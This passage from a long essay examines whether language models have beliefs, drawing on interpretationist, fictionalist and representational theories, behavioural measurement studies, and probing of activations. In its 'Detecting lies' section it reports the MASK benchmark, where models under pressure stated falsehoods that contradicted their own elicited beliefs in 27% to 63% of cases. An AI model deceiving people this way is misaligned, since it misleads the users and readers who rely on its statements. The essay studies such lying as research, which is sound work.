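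Chalmers and Goldstein both ascribe these states to something smaller than a whole model. For Chalmers, it is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. This removes some apparent contradictions. If a model tells two users different things about where a file is, they may be talking to two agents, each with consistent beliefs.

### Deep and shallow concepts

People treat some mental words less superficially than interpretationists treat "belief". Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, calls a mental concept deep if it applies only to states that come about in a particular way, and shallow if it applies more or less regardless of how they come about. His main example is aphantasia, a condition in which people report having no mental images. Many of them can still do tasks that others do with mental images, such as judging whether two objects seen from different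 angles are the same shape. People conclude that they do these tasks without mental images, rather than with an unusual kind of mental image, because "mental image" refers partly to how the task is done.

Shevlin counts nausea and pain as deep, and belief and desire as shallow. On this view, a fact about how a language model works could show that it does not feel nausea, but would be much less likely to show that it has no beliefs. He compares "swim", which people don't normally apply to submarines, with "fly", which they readily apply to aeroplanes. One objection is that this difference between two English verbs is of no interest to a physicist. Shevlin largely accepts the objection, but thinks the ordinary meaning still matters to a user who wants to know whether a chatbot understands them.

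The concept of belief may require more than a pattern in behaviour. Krzysztof Posłajko argues that the ordinary concept requires stored internal states that cause behaviour. Schwitzgebel suspects that it has both behavioural and internal elements, so philosophers could reasonably make it more precise in either direction. Shevlin sets aside the question of what it takes for a state to have content, and he admits that anyone with a demanding theory of content may find his argument incomplete. Fodor and Dretske would object on this point.

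### Make-believe and role play

Others think ascriptions of belief to chatbots are useful but not literally true. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that, according to most theories of meaning, words have meaning only because speakers have certain intentions, follow conventions or stand in the right causal relations to things. Mallory thinks the chatbots of the time met none of these conditions, so their output was literally meaningless. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* defends the same conclusion by arguing that models lack the right kinds of intentions.

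People learn things from chatbots, and Mallory explains this as a kind of make-believe. Someone told that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns where the town is by imagining Italy as a boot, without believing that it is one. Likewise, users learn about the world by treating a chatbot's output as if someone had said it. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on his chatbot ELIZA for months, yet asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Weizenbaum thought such users were deluded, but on Mallory's account she may only have been absorbed in a game.

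Cappelen and Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that people who say ChatGPT answered a question are neither pretending nor speaking loosely. Someone who says their refrigerator is angry will take it back if asked whether refrigerators get angry, but someone who says ChatGPT told them how to get from Heathrow to central London will probably insist that it did and describe the directions. Loose talk also allows words such as "roughly". Dinner can be ready in roughly an hour, but "Claude roughly answered my question" means that the answer was incomplete, not that Claude did something similar to answering. One can also say that Simon and ChatGPT both answered, with no sign that "answered" changes meaning mid-sentence.

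They think pretence fits no better. Children get tired of pretending and stop, but users never seem to. Children can also decide that a broom is now a dragon instead of a horse, whereas users do not decide that the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" will count as a question about films.

These arguments are fairly strong against the idea that users knowingly play a game. They are weaker against forms of make-believe that take no effort, since people can talk about the Italian boot all their lives without tiring of it. They are also about what people mean, and people can sincerely mean something false. Cappelen and Dever treat users' judgements as evidence that can be overturned, so they would still need to answer anyone with independent reasons to think that models lack beliefs. Most of their examples are about answering and understanding, and people might be quicker to retract a claim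 that ChatGPT believes something.

In 2023 Murray Shanahan and his colleagues proposed that a chatbot plays the role of a character, so people can apply words such as "believes" to the character without thinking that the chatbot is like a human being. In *Talking about Large Language Models*, Shanahan denies that a bare model has beliefs in the full sense, though he thinks the word "belief" becomes more appropriate as people embed models in larger systems that interact with the world.

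Actors can play distressed characters because they have beliefs and intentions of their own, including beliefs about how distressed people behave. Cappelen and Dever therefore object that a model that only played someone who believes Madrid is the capital of Spain would need a richer mind than a model that believed it. Shanahan and his colleagues meant role play mainly as a helpful way of thinking, so they need not accept this. But if there is no actor, they still have to explain why the character is so consistent. Shevlin considers the answer that models stitch together fragments of human writing, as in the Surrealist game where each player adds to a drawing after seeing only part of it. He finds this plausible for early models that drifted between voices, but much less plausible for assistants that keep a stable personality while searching the web and using other programs.

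### The thermostat

If belief is only a pattern in behaviour, very simple machines might have beliefs. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, accepted this in 1979 in "Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines". He described a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is a degree below the chosen temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise does nothing. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and the goal that the room should be OK. He did not ascribe to it any beliefs about what heat is or about being a thermostat.

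McCarthy knew that people can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it. He compared ascribing them to counting zero and one as numbers. Nobody would need numbers if every collection had at most one thing in it, but arithmetic would be more awkward without zero and one. Similarly, a general theory of belief might be simpler if it included the most trivial cases, such as thermostats.

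Critics cite the thermostat as a reason to reject interpretationism. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that the theory ascribes mental states to too many artificial systems. If thermostats have beliefs, learning that language models do too tells us little.

Interpretationists can consistently deny that thermostats have beliefs. "It switches the heating on below 19 degrees" is as easy to use as "it wants the room to be OK and believes that it is too cold", and at least as accurate. Lederman and Mahowald compare explanations with their alternatives, so they can reject the thermostat's beliefs for the same reason as ELIZA's. But what something believes may then depend on who is trying to explain it. Dennett's Martians could easily predict people from physics, so belief would not give them a more tractable explanation of anybody. Christian List raises a related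 worry in *Can AI systems have free will?*, that Dennett's definition of an intentional system seems to make agency depend largely on the observer. Dennett can reply that the pattern exists whether or not a Martian needs it, but the same is true of the pattern in the thermostat's behaviour.

Dennett himself preferred to say that the difference is one of degree. He pointed out that one could connect the same thermostat to a water tank or a train, and it would then regulate the water level or the speed, so nothing about the device itself makes its states about temperature. Now suppose engineers give it cameras, a way of checking whether anyone is at home, and the ability to order fuel. It would then be much harder to connect it to something else and have its behaviour still make sense, so its states could be about fewer things. Eventually its states become so closely tied to one environment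 that people start to call them representations, but Dennett did not think there was a precise point at which this happens.

Chalmers accepts that very simple systems can have quasi-beliefs, even a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. This is only a small problem for him, because he doesn't claim that quasi-beliefs are beliefs. An interpretationist who accepts that such simple systems have beliefs must explain what is special about people's beliefs, perhaps by pointing to their number and variety and to how they combine in reasoning.

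### Rival interpretations

The other main objection is that many incompatible sets of beliefs and desires can fit the same behaviour. If a model agrees with a user that a bridge is open, it may believe this and want to be truthful, or it may believe that the bridge is closed and want to please the user. Further behaviour can often decide such cases, for instance if the model also agrees with a user who says the bridge is closed. But some rival interpretations give the same prediction for every choice a system could make.

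Suppose a delivery robot can cross a bridge or take a detour. On a standard model of rational choice, it multiplies the value of each outcome by how probable it thinks that outcome is, adds up the results, and picks the option with the higher total:

$$V(a)=\sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability the robot gives to a situation $s$, such as the bridge's being open, and $u(a,s)$ is the value it puts on doing $a$ in that situation. Two interpreters might describe the robot as follows:

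| Interpretation | Option | Value if open | Value if closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% confident that the bridge is open | cross | 8 | −4 | 2 |
| | detour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% confident that the bridge is open | cross | 5 | −10 | 2 |
| | detour | 0.625 | 2.5 | 1 |

The second interpreter multiplies the probability that the bridge is open by 1.6 and divides every value in that situation by 1.6. The interpreter does the same with 0.4 for the situation in which the bridge is closed. These changes cancel out, so any option the robot might have keeps the same total under both interpretations. The robot's choices therefore can't show whether it is 50% or 80% confident that the bridge is open.

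An interpretationist can prefer the first interpretation because it is simpler. It gives the detour the same value whether or not the bridge is open, whereas the second makes the same drive four times as valuable when the bridge is closed, for no apparent reason. Davidson also required interpreters to be charitable, which roughly means finding a system's beliefs mostly true and reasonable. If the robot's records show that the bridge is open on half of all days, the robot ought to be 50% confident that it is open. Asking the robot would also help, but only if the interpreter can assume that it is sincere and knows what its words mean.

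These principles leave some cases undecided. In "Real Patterns", Dennett imagines two observers of the same behaviour, one using a simple pattern with many exceptions and the other a complicated pattern with few. They ascribe different beliefs and even make different predictions, but both do well enough to rely on their method. Dennett accepts that there may be no further fact about which of them has found the real beliefs. Davidson compared this kind of indeterminacy to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. That comparison understates the problem for the robot, since 50°F and 10°C are the same temperature, but being 50% confident is not the same as being 80% confident.

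A representationalist would look inside the robot. If one register holds 0.5 and others hold 8, −4 and 1, and the robot multiplies and adds these numbers to make its choice, the first interpretation seems clearly right. Dennett could reply that the register represents a probability only because of how it affects what the robot does. But that effect may not show up in the robot's normal choices. To detect it, an engineer might have to change the register to 0.2, leave the other numbers alone and see whether the robot switches to the detour, since crossing would then be worth only −1.6. An interpretationist who counts the result as part of the pattern can also prefer the first interpretation, but must then accept that the pattern includes how the robot behaves when someone changes its internal state.

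## Measuring belief from behaviour alone

An interpretationist still needs to know how well ascribing beliefs to a particular language model explains its behaviour. In September 2026 the economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder tried to measure this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked models many questions that ought to depend on the same degree of belief, and tested whether a single hidden number could predict all the answers.

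### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder used three kinds of case. In the medical cases, the model read details such as a patient's age, body mass index and smoking status, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. Other cases came from transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown was whether a particular player was one. The rest described social science experiments, and the unknown was whether the average result would be higher in condition A than in condition B.

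There were 500 cases of each kind, and Smolin and Wilder put 16 questions about each case to nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. In three of the questions, the model had to estimate how likely the unknown was, as a number, as a range, and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In the other 13, it had to make a decision. One of these was just whether to screen the patient, for example, and the other 12 added a rule or a payoff. The model might have to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%, or decide whether to screen if missing a case was twice as bad as screening a healthy person, or decide whether to take a bet that won 2 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. Anyone who wants the best result on average should make the same choice in all three situations.

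Let $z$ be the model's degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that this patient has the disease. For each yes-or-no decision, Smolin and Wilder assume that

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a=1\mid z)=\alpha+\beta\,\text{logit}(z),\qquad \beta>0$$

Here $a=1$ means that the model says yes, and the logit of a probability $p$ is the logarithm of its odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Each question has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Together they fix a threshold, the value of $z$ at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and $\beta$ determines how sharply its answers change around that threshold. The numerical probability that the model states is assumed to equal $z$ on average, with some random variation. This assumption sets the scale of $z$, because with only the yes-or-no decisions one could stretch or shift $\text{logit}(z)$ and adjust every $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to compensate.

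The test is informative only if the formula is this restrictive. Thirteen yes-or-no answers can form $2^{13}=8{,}192$ patterns. One could number the patterns, use the number as $z$, and give each question a table that converts $z$ back into an answer. A single number would then fit any behaviour, including answers chosen by coin toss. Predicting answers that were not used to work out $z$ rules this out, but a flexible enough formula could still predict behaviour that looks nothing like belief. For example, a model might accept a bet when the disease seemed very unlikely or very likely and refuse it in between. Requiring $\beta$ to be positive excludes this, since a higher $z$ must then always make a yes more likely.

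### A stated 60% and a bet

Suppose a model says there is a 60% chance that a patient has kidney disease, and someone offers it the bet that wins 2 points or loses 1. The bet is worth

$$0.6\times 2-0.4\times 1=0.8$$

points on average, so a coherent believer who wants points should accept. In general, a bet that wins $r$ points or loses 1 is worth taking if the probability is above $1/(r+1)$, which is one third here.

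The formula allows for some randomness. If a model's threshold is exactly one third, the odds that it accepts are $3^\beta$ to 1, because odds of 1.5 (60%) are three times odds of 0.5 (one third). If $\beta$ is 1, it accepts 75% of the time, and if $\beta$ is 5, more than 99% of the time.

Now suppose that the model's threshold for bets is 70%, although the payoffs make a bet favourable at any probability above one third. With a $\beta$ of 5, it accepts only about 10% of the time. A single $z$ still predicts both of its answers, even though they look contradictory because the model reports 60% and usually turns down a bet that is favourable at 60%. Smolin and Wilder therefore separate two kinds of coherence, since a model's answers may all depend on one number even if the model does not use that number as its instructions require.

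Smolin and Wilder found that the weaker models often needed to be more confident to accept a bet than to make the same choice under another description. In the strongest models, the description made almost no difference. They suggest that the weaker models have degrees of belief but may not hold them as probabilities. Alternatively, these models may have been averse to risk.

### How well the number predicts

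For each model and each kind of case, Smolin and Wilder estimated the formulas on some of the cases and tested them on new ones. They worked out $z$ from the three likelihood questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured how often the predictions correctly ranked two cases in which the model had answered differently, where chance would give 50%. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of these pairs correctly and accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models did much worse, and the results broadly improved with general capability. Adding a second hidden number, or replacing the straight line in the formula with a more flexible rising curve, made almost no difference.

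A harder test used one $\alpha$ and one $\beta$ for all the decisions with a stated rule or payoff. If $\tau$ is the threshold that the instructions imply, the formula becomes

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a=1\mid z)=\alpha+\beta\,[\text{logit}(z)-\text{logit}(\tau)]$$

Smolin and Wilder then fitted the formula to data without bets and used it to predict bets, or fitted it to data on kidney disease and Werewolf and used it to predict decisions about experiments. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases almost perfectly and accounted for about 60% to 80% of the variation. Predictions for the weaker models became considerably less accurate. This is better evidence of belief than the first test, because someone who knew only a model's habits with one type of question would have little reason to expect them to carry over to another.

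For the best models, the single question that asked for a probability gave over 90% of the above-chance accuracy that Smolin and Wilder got from the full set of answers. Asking a strong model for a probability is therefore a good way to predict what it will do in cases like these. However, all the cases concerned one yes-or-no unknown, with the evidence supplied in the prompt, and Smolin and Wilder say that longer tasks still need testing.

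### Evidence of incoherence

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found much larger gaps between models' stated answers and their actions. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about future events on the forecasting site Metaculus. Separately, they gave each model the market's probability and an imaginary $100, and asked it to bet.

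If a model gives an event a 60% probability and the market price implies 75%, a contract that pays $1 if the event happens costs 75 cents but is worth only 60 cents by the model's estimate. The model should bet against the event, even though it rates the event as more likely than not. Each of the seven models bet on the side its elicited confidence favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side in most cases. Nearly all of the models had chosen the right side when the bet was on a fair coin, so they could handle the basic task.

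The models mostly bet on the same side whether Pal and colleagues asked them to maximise money or its logarithm. A single number might therefore have predicted their bets in both versions, but it would not have been the confidence the models reported. The models may have been responding only to the market price, which was the same in both versions.

Pal and colleagues also gave models a search tool that they said would always return the right answer to a trivia question. Models sometimes failed to use it even when their confidence in their own answer was near zero. Well-calibrated models did not reliably act on their confidence either, and the average correlation between calibration and consistency was only 0.17. A model can be correct on 80% of the answers it marks "80%" and still not act in line with that confidence.

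Two later studies disagree about what stated confidence is useful for. According to *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), it helps predict whether an answer is right, but models usually answer even when the penalty for a mistake makes abstaining the better choice. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer a question, report their confidence, and then decide whether to give the answer to a user. Their confidence was more closely related to that decision than to whether the answer was correct, which would make it a good guide to behaviour but a doubtful estimate of the probability of being right.

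Wilder had also worked on a stricter test with Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. A model might give many patients the same 30% chance of heart disease. If that figure includes everything the model uses to judge whether they are ill, its diagnoses should not help predict which of them are ill. If the patients it diagnoses with heart disease have it more often than the others, the diagnoses use information that the stated probability leaves out.

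Yamin and colleagues tested this with four models on four medical tasks, and all 16 combinations failed. The failures were often small. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability improved predictions of who was ill by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning, and about 15% for the much weaker Llama 4 Scout. The models' choices usually shifted in the right direction as their stated probabilities rose, with one combination a clear exception.

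Random variation may explain part of this failure. If a model would say 25% one time and 35% the next, a single report measures its belief imperfectly, and a decision made separately gives further evidence about that belief. Smolin and Wilder avoid much of this problem by inferring $z$ from all 16 answers. When they checked whether decisions contained extra information about the truth, they found little in highly capable models, less than 5% on their relative measure.

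Models can also be incoherent when they respond to new evidence. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found that some methods of updating a model on evidence gave nearly the result Bayes' rule requires, while in others the model seemed to use a learned shortcut. The shortcut often did better on the task. Suppose a model gives a patient a 50% chance of having a disease and says a symptom is twice as common in people with the disease as in people without it. If the patient has the symptom, Bayes' rule requires the model to raise its estimate to 67%. If the model says 85%, it contradicts its own figures, but 85% may be closer to the truth if it was wrong about how common the symptom is.

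These results don't refute the claim that models have beliefs. People also contradict themselves, and Yamin and colleagues point out that someone can sincerely hold beliefs that break the rules of probability. But the results do show that the probability a model states may not be the belief it acts on. They differ from Smolin and Wilder's results partly because Smolin and Wilder tested newer models, while most of those Pal and colleagues used date from 2024. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* likewise reports that larger and more capable models assign probabilities that fit Bayes' theorem better. Smolin and Wilder's main test is also more lenient, because it lets each type of decision have its own threshold.

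### The model or the conversation

A degree of belief has to belong to something, and in a blog post Wilder lists the candidates: the bare model, the model with a particular set of instructions, the model with a whole conversation history, and the different personas that one model can adopt. Smolin and Wilder ran a branching experiment to compare the model with the single conversation.

They gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 30 cases of each kind and had them reason about each case five separate times, without asking for a number. They then had the model continue each piece of reasoning five times and give a probability each time. This produced 25 probabilities per case, in five groups of five, with the same reasoning behind each group. If the probabilities depended only on the model's weights and the facts of the case, those from the same group would be no more alike than those from different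 groups.

The shared reasoning accounted for about half of the variation among answers to the same case. For instance, a model might reach about 30% in one chain of reasoning and about 50% in another, and then give answers close to those figures. Smolin and Wilder also predicted a model's decisions from probabilities it had stated after either the same reasoning or different reasoning about the same case. The predictions were generally better when the reasoning was the same, but they usually had some success even when it was different.

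So it is useful to ascribe some beliefs to the model and others to a single conversation. The share of one half does not measure how large the differences were, since it would be the same if all 25 answers lay between 29% and 31%. It also does not show that each conversation is a separate believer, as Chalmers's view of quasi-beliefs might suggest. A person who thought about the same patient on five different days might also reach five conclusions, although a person would normally remember the earlier ones, while the five conversations have no access to one another.

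*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses Dutch books, sets of bets that are certain to lose money, to compare probabilities collected from separate conversations with those collected within one. If exactly one of two outcomes must happen and a model gives them probabilities of 60% and 50%, those probabilities imply fair prices of $0.60 and $0.50 for contracts that each pay $1 if their outcome happens. Buying both costs $1.10 and returns $1 whichever outcome happens. Probabilities from separate conversations were often incoherent in this way, while stronger models were mostly coherent within one conversation. This fits the idea that the conversation holds the belief, but a model's earlier answers are also part of its input within a conversation, so it can make later answers consistent with them.

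A model may not keep a stable state even within a single conversation. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, a model secretly picks a target and answers yes-or-no questions while a user tries to guess it. The target tends to shift as the game goes on. Because the model never writes down its choice, its later answers only have to be consistent with its earlier ones, and many targets may fit those.

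### Detecting lies

Tests of honesty depend on what the speaker believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) count a statement as a lie only if the speaker believes it is false and intends someone else to believe it. A model that states a falsehood it believes is therefore inaccurate but not dishonest.

One of the facts Ren and colleagues use is that the poverty rate in the United States was 11.4% in 2020. A "pressure prompt" for this fact might ask the model to write a press statement for a client who wants the rate to look lower than 5%. Separately, they ask the model about the rate three times in a neutral way. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions to check that the answers agree. They treat consistent answers as the model's belief and record inconsistent answers as no belief. They count the model as lying if its answer under pressure contradicts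 its belief.

On about 1,500 examples, the widely used models of early 2025 lied between 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of the time. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate and passed the consistency checks more often, but they were not more honest.

The method assumes that a model has the same belief when it writes the press statement as when it answers the neutral questions. Ren and colleagues try to ensure this by leaving out prompts that could change the model's belief, such as ones that claim new evidence. But the pressured and neutral answers come from different conversations, and the branching experiment suggests that beliefs can differ between conversations even without new evidence. This matters less for well-known facts than for uncertain judgements about a patient, because a model that gives the same figure every time it is asked probably didn't reach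 a different one while writing a press statement.

Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether its statement had been true. Its replies agreed with their verdicts 83.6% of the time. That is some evidence that the model could tell its statement was false, but it may have worked this out only when asked.

Ren and colleagues also assume an intention to deceive. They choose situations in which a false statement could plausibly mislead someone, but do not check each answer for intent. A model that writes a misleading press statement may intend readers to believe it, or may be producing the kind of text the user asked for. The benchmark counts both as lies. Smolin and Wilder think their results support tests like this one by showing that strong models have beliefs that can be found out by asking. That helps with the belief half of the definition, but they did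 not measure intentions.

### What the hidden number could be

Some researchers avoid claims about hidden states. *BASIL* (2025), a study of how a user's opinion changes the probabilities given in models' answers, calls these probabilities "beliefs" without assuming that they correspond to anything inside the model. Belief in this sense is an intervening variable as MacCorquodale and Meehl defined it, because a model's answers are enough to make it true that the model has the belief.

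The number $z$ is harder to classify. It is a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that a statistical model uses to explain observations. Psychologists have used latent variables since 1904, when Charles Spearman used one for general intelligence. In 2003 Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that such models make sense only if one takes the latent variable to be real.

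Part of their argument is about whether a quantity depends on the data used to measure it, or the data depend on the quantity. Socioeconomic status is calculated from income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise changes it, and one can treat it as just a summary of the three. Intelligence testing rests on the opposite assumption, that differences in intelligence lead to differences in the answers. In Smolin and Wilder's formula, the answers likewise depend on $z$.

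Borsboom and colleagues also argue that a latent variable cannot be just a weighted sum of the answers. If it were, every set of questions would define its own variable, and it would make no sense to say that two tests measured the same thing. Smolin and Wilder assume that two tests can measure the same thing when they infer $z$ from likelihood questions and use it to predict bets. Finally, Borsboom and colleagues argue that an estimate can be mistaken only if there is a true value. If a psychologist could be wrong in concluding from a test that John is more intelligent than Jane, "there must be something to be wrong about".

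Smolin and Wilder accept that a good fit does not show that the latent variable exists. If people toss coins and a researcher scores the tosses as test answers, the results fit a standard latent-variable model perfectly. Coin tosses would fail Smolin and Wilder's test, since they do not help predict one another. But a network could pass the test without having the latent variable if, as in the bridge example, different parts of it produced different answers. One number would predict both the bets and the screening decisions if the parts that produced them gave similar weight to a patient's age and blood pressure.

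The argument about error also doesn't show that the model represents $z$ internally. Someone who sees a fair coin land heads seven times out of ten might wrongly estimate that it has a 70% chance of landing heads. The chance has a true value, but nothing in the coin represents it. Similarly, $z$ is more than a summary of the 16 answers that Smolin and Wilder collected, but its true value could be only a fact about how the model would answer if someone asked it these questions indefinitely. An interpretationist can accept this kind of realism without believing in internal representations.

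Borsboom and colleagues warn that even a real latent variable may not describe what happens inside an individual. If people at John's level of intelligence get a question right 70% of the time, John may have a 70% chance of getting it right, or 70% of those people may always get it right and the rest never. Psychologists cannot find out which is true by asking John repeatedly, because he will remember the question. But researchers can ask a language model the same question many times, each in a fresh conversation. The branching experiment did this and showed that one model's answers to the same case vary.

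But asking a question repeatedly shows only how the answers are distributed. The two charging robots described earlier would get the same $z$ for "the dock is free", although they work differently inside. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. Researchers would have to change the model's activations to show that one internal state produces the answers.

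## Looking for beliefs inside a language model

Anyone with access to a language model's weights can read all of its activations and change any of them, which nobody can do with a human brain. But activations are only lists of numbers, so a researcher who says that some of them represent an open bridge needs a theory of content, an account of what makes a state stand for one thing rather than another.

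### What makes an activation pattern a representation

Suppose a certain pattern of activations appears when a model processes text about an open bridge. Whether that pattern represents the bridge depends on what gives an internal state its content. Goldstein and Levinstein survey the main theories of content and argue that language models satisfy important conditions from each.

On informational theories, the pattern can represent an open bridge only if it carries information about whether the bridge is open. For Dretske, a state carries the information that P if, under suitable background conditions, P is certain given that state. Others require only that the state make P more likely. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses mutual information:

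$$I(z,R)=H(z)-H(z\mid R)$$

Here $H(z)$ is the uncertainty about a feature $z$, in bits, and $H(z\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the state $R$. If the bridge is open half the time, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the pattern appears 90% of the time when the bridge is open and 10% when it is closed, knowing whether the pattern is there removes about 0.53 bits.

Carrying information about something isn't enough to represent it, because smoke carries information about fire without representing it. Dretske's strict version also leaves no room for error, since a state that guaranteed that the bridge was open could never be wrong about it. His solution was that a state represents what it carried information about while the system was learning, so it can be wrong later.

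On causal theories, a pattern of activations represents whatever normally causes it. A mule painted with stripes can make someone think of a zebra, and Fodor had to explain why the thought isn't about painted mules. He answered that the mule has this effect only because zebras do, whereas zebras' effect doesn't depend on the mule's. Text-only models seem to fail causal conditions, since objects such as bridges don't act on them directly. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that bridges cause people to write about bridges, and that this writing shapes the activations. Causal theories have to allow indirect connections in any case. A barometer represents a coming storm, for example, although the storm doesn't cause the reading and a fall in air pressure causes both.

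Structural theories require the relations among a system's states to match the relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map correspond to distances on the ground. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that the activations of Llama-2 models for place names were arranged much like the places themselves. But structure alone doesn't determine what the states represent. A map and its mirror image have the same distances, so the distances can't determine which side is east.

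On teleosemantic theories, what a state represents depends on its function, usually one that evolution gave it. Toads with perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving things caught more flies, so these states have the function of detecting such things. Training similarly selects a model's weights by keeping changes that reduce prediction errors. Goldstein and Levinstein think it doesn't matter that mutations are random while changes to weights are not. It is less clear what training selects a pattern to detect. The bridge pattern helped the model predict words, so its function might be to track bridges or only to track sentences about them. Philosophers have a similar problem with the toad, whose states could represent flies or just small dark things.

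Chalmers divides the principles behind these theories into upstream ones, which concern what produces a state, and downstream ones, which concern what the system does with it. He thinks information, an upstream principle, works well for perception but poorly for concepts such as addition and democracy. Use, a downstream principle, works better for those concepts but often leaves several possible contents. Many philosophers therefore combine the two.

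### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

These are theories of representation in general, and Dretske's bacteria have representations without having beliefs. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask more specifically whether a model internally marks sentences as true or false and uses this mark, together with other information, to work out what to write. They accept that many theories of belief require no such mark. They look for one because researchers can easily see inside a model, and because they thought its behaviour provided little evidence. Researchers can offer a model a bet, for instance, but cannot pay it if it wins. The concern about behavioural evidence has weakened since 2024, because models now carry out long tasks and Smolin and Wilder can predict models' decisions from the probabilities the models state.

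Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. One condition, accuracy, requires the representation to be mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs. A representation that responds equally to "Paris is the capital of France" and "Lyon is the capital of France", because both are about capitals, fails this condition. They require accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. They accept that a model trained on lies might in principle have false but reasonable beliefs, but point out that reasonableness is much harder to test than truth.

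A probe's accuracy on a test set is also not enough to show that it detects truth, because researchers can only use sentences whose truth is settled. Almost all the true sentences in such a set are also widely believed and easy to verify online, so the probe might be detecting either of those properties instead. Researchers would need questions such as whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct to separate these properties from truth, and nobody can mark a model's answers to those.

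A representation is coherent if it marks sentences as true or false in a logically consistent way that does not depend on wording. It is incoherent if it marks "seven is larger than two" as true and "two is smaller than seven" as false. It should also cover compound sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues used this idea to train a probe without telling it which sentences were true. Herrmann and Levinstein found that the method was fragile, and argue that too many properties other than truth are also coherent. For example, the sentences true in some imaginary world fit together as well as those true in ours.

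Uniformity means that the same method of decoding the mark works for every subject. A pattern that marks truths about the sizes of numbers but not about the locations of cities fails this condition, and so does one whose direction reverses when the subject changes. Herrmann and Levinstein call the requirement pragmatic because its purpose is to let researchers find out what a model believes about things they have not tested. They allow that a model might track truth piecemeal, and would then have beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. Fodor and Dretske could therefore drop uniformity and still hold that beliefs are representations.

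The last condition is use. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's imaginary tests, a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. Researchers then push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model switches to the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the mark. If it still recommends the umbrella, the mark fails the condition, at least in this case. Use is hard to test more generally because what a model does with its beliefs also depends on its goals. For example, true beliefs can help a model either inform people or mislead them.

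### Decoding the board and using it

The 2023 experiment with a network trained on Othello moves remains the clearest illustration of the difference between decoding a property and showing that a model uses it, though the network was far simpler than today's chatbots. Probes decoded the board position from the network's activations almost perfectly, but Goldstein and Levinstein describe how this could have happened even if the network did not represent the board. The activations might have preserved only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules of Othello during its own training and used them to compute the position from that list.

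A network computes its activations from its input, so the activations cannot contain more information about the board than the moves do, and the moves already determine the whole board. A powerful enough probe could therefore work out the board from the moves alone. This is one reason researchers often prefer linear probes, which can only multiply each activation by a fixed number, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. If such a probe succeeds, the network must have done most of the computation needed to get from the moves to the board, though it may not use the result.

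Yetman makes the same point with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets and about which inks the printer had in stock, but someone who uses it to find their way relies only on the information about the streets. Someone who used it only to soak up spilled milk would be using the map but not its information. Yetman holds that a state represents something if a system can exploit the information the state carries about that thing, doing so enables reliable behaviour towards it, and the state is part of the mechanism behind that behaviour.

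Kenneth Li and colleagues changed the network's activations to test whether it used the board information that the probe had found. When they altered the activations so that the probe read a white tile in place of a black one, the network predicted moves that suited the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce. A network that merely stored the list of moves would not be expected to respond this way. Damaging almost any part of a network will affect its output, but random damage is unlikely to produce the right moves for a board with one different tile.

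Later work qualified these findings but did not overturn them. Neel Nanda and colleagues got much better results from linear probes when they classified each tile as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. That label switches each turn even when the tile's colour stays the same, so researchers looking for a fixed "black" direction were looking for the wrong thing. Others found that the network seemed to choose its moves from the board using thousands of special-purpose rules, not a few general ones. Goldstein and Levinstein think this may make its behaviour less like that of someone reasoning about a board, even if it does represent the board.

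### The search for a direction of truth

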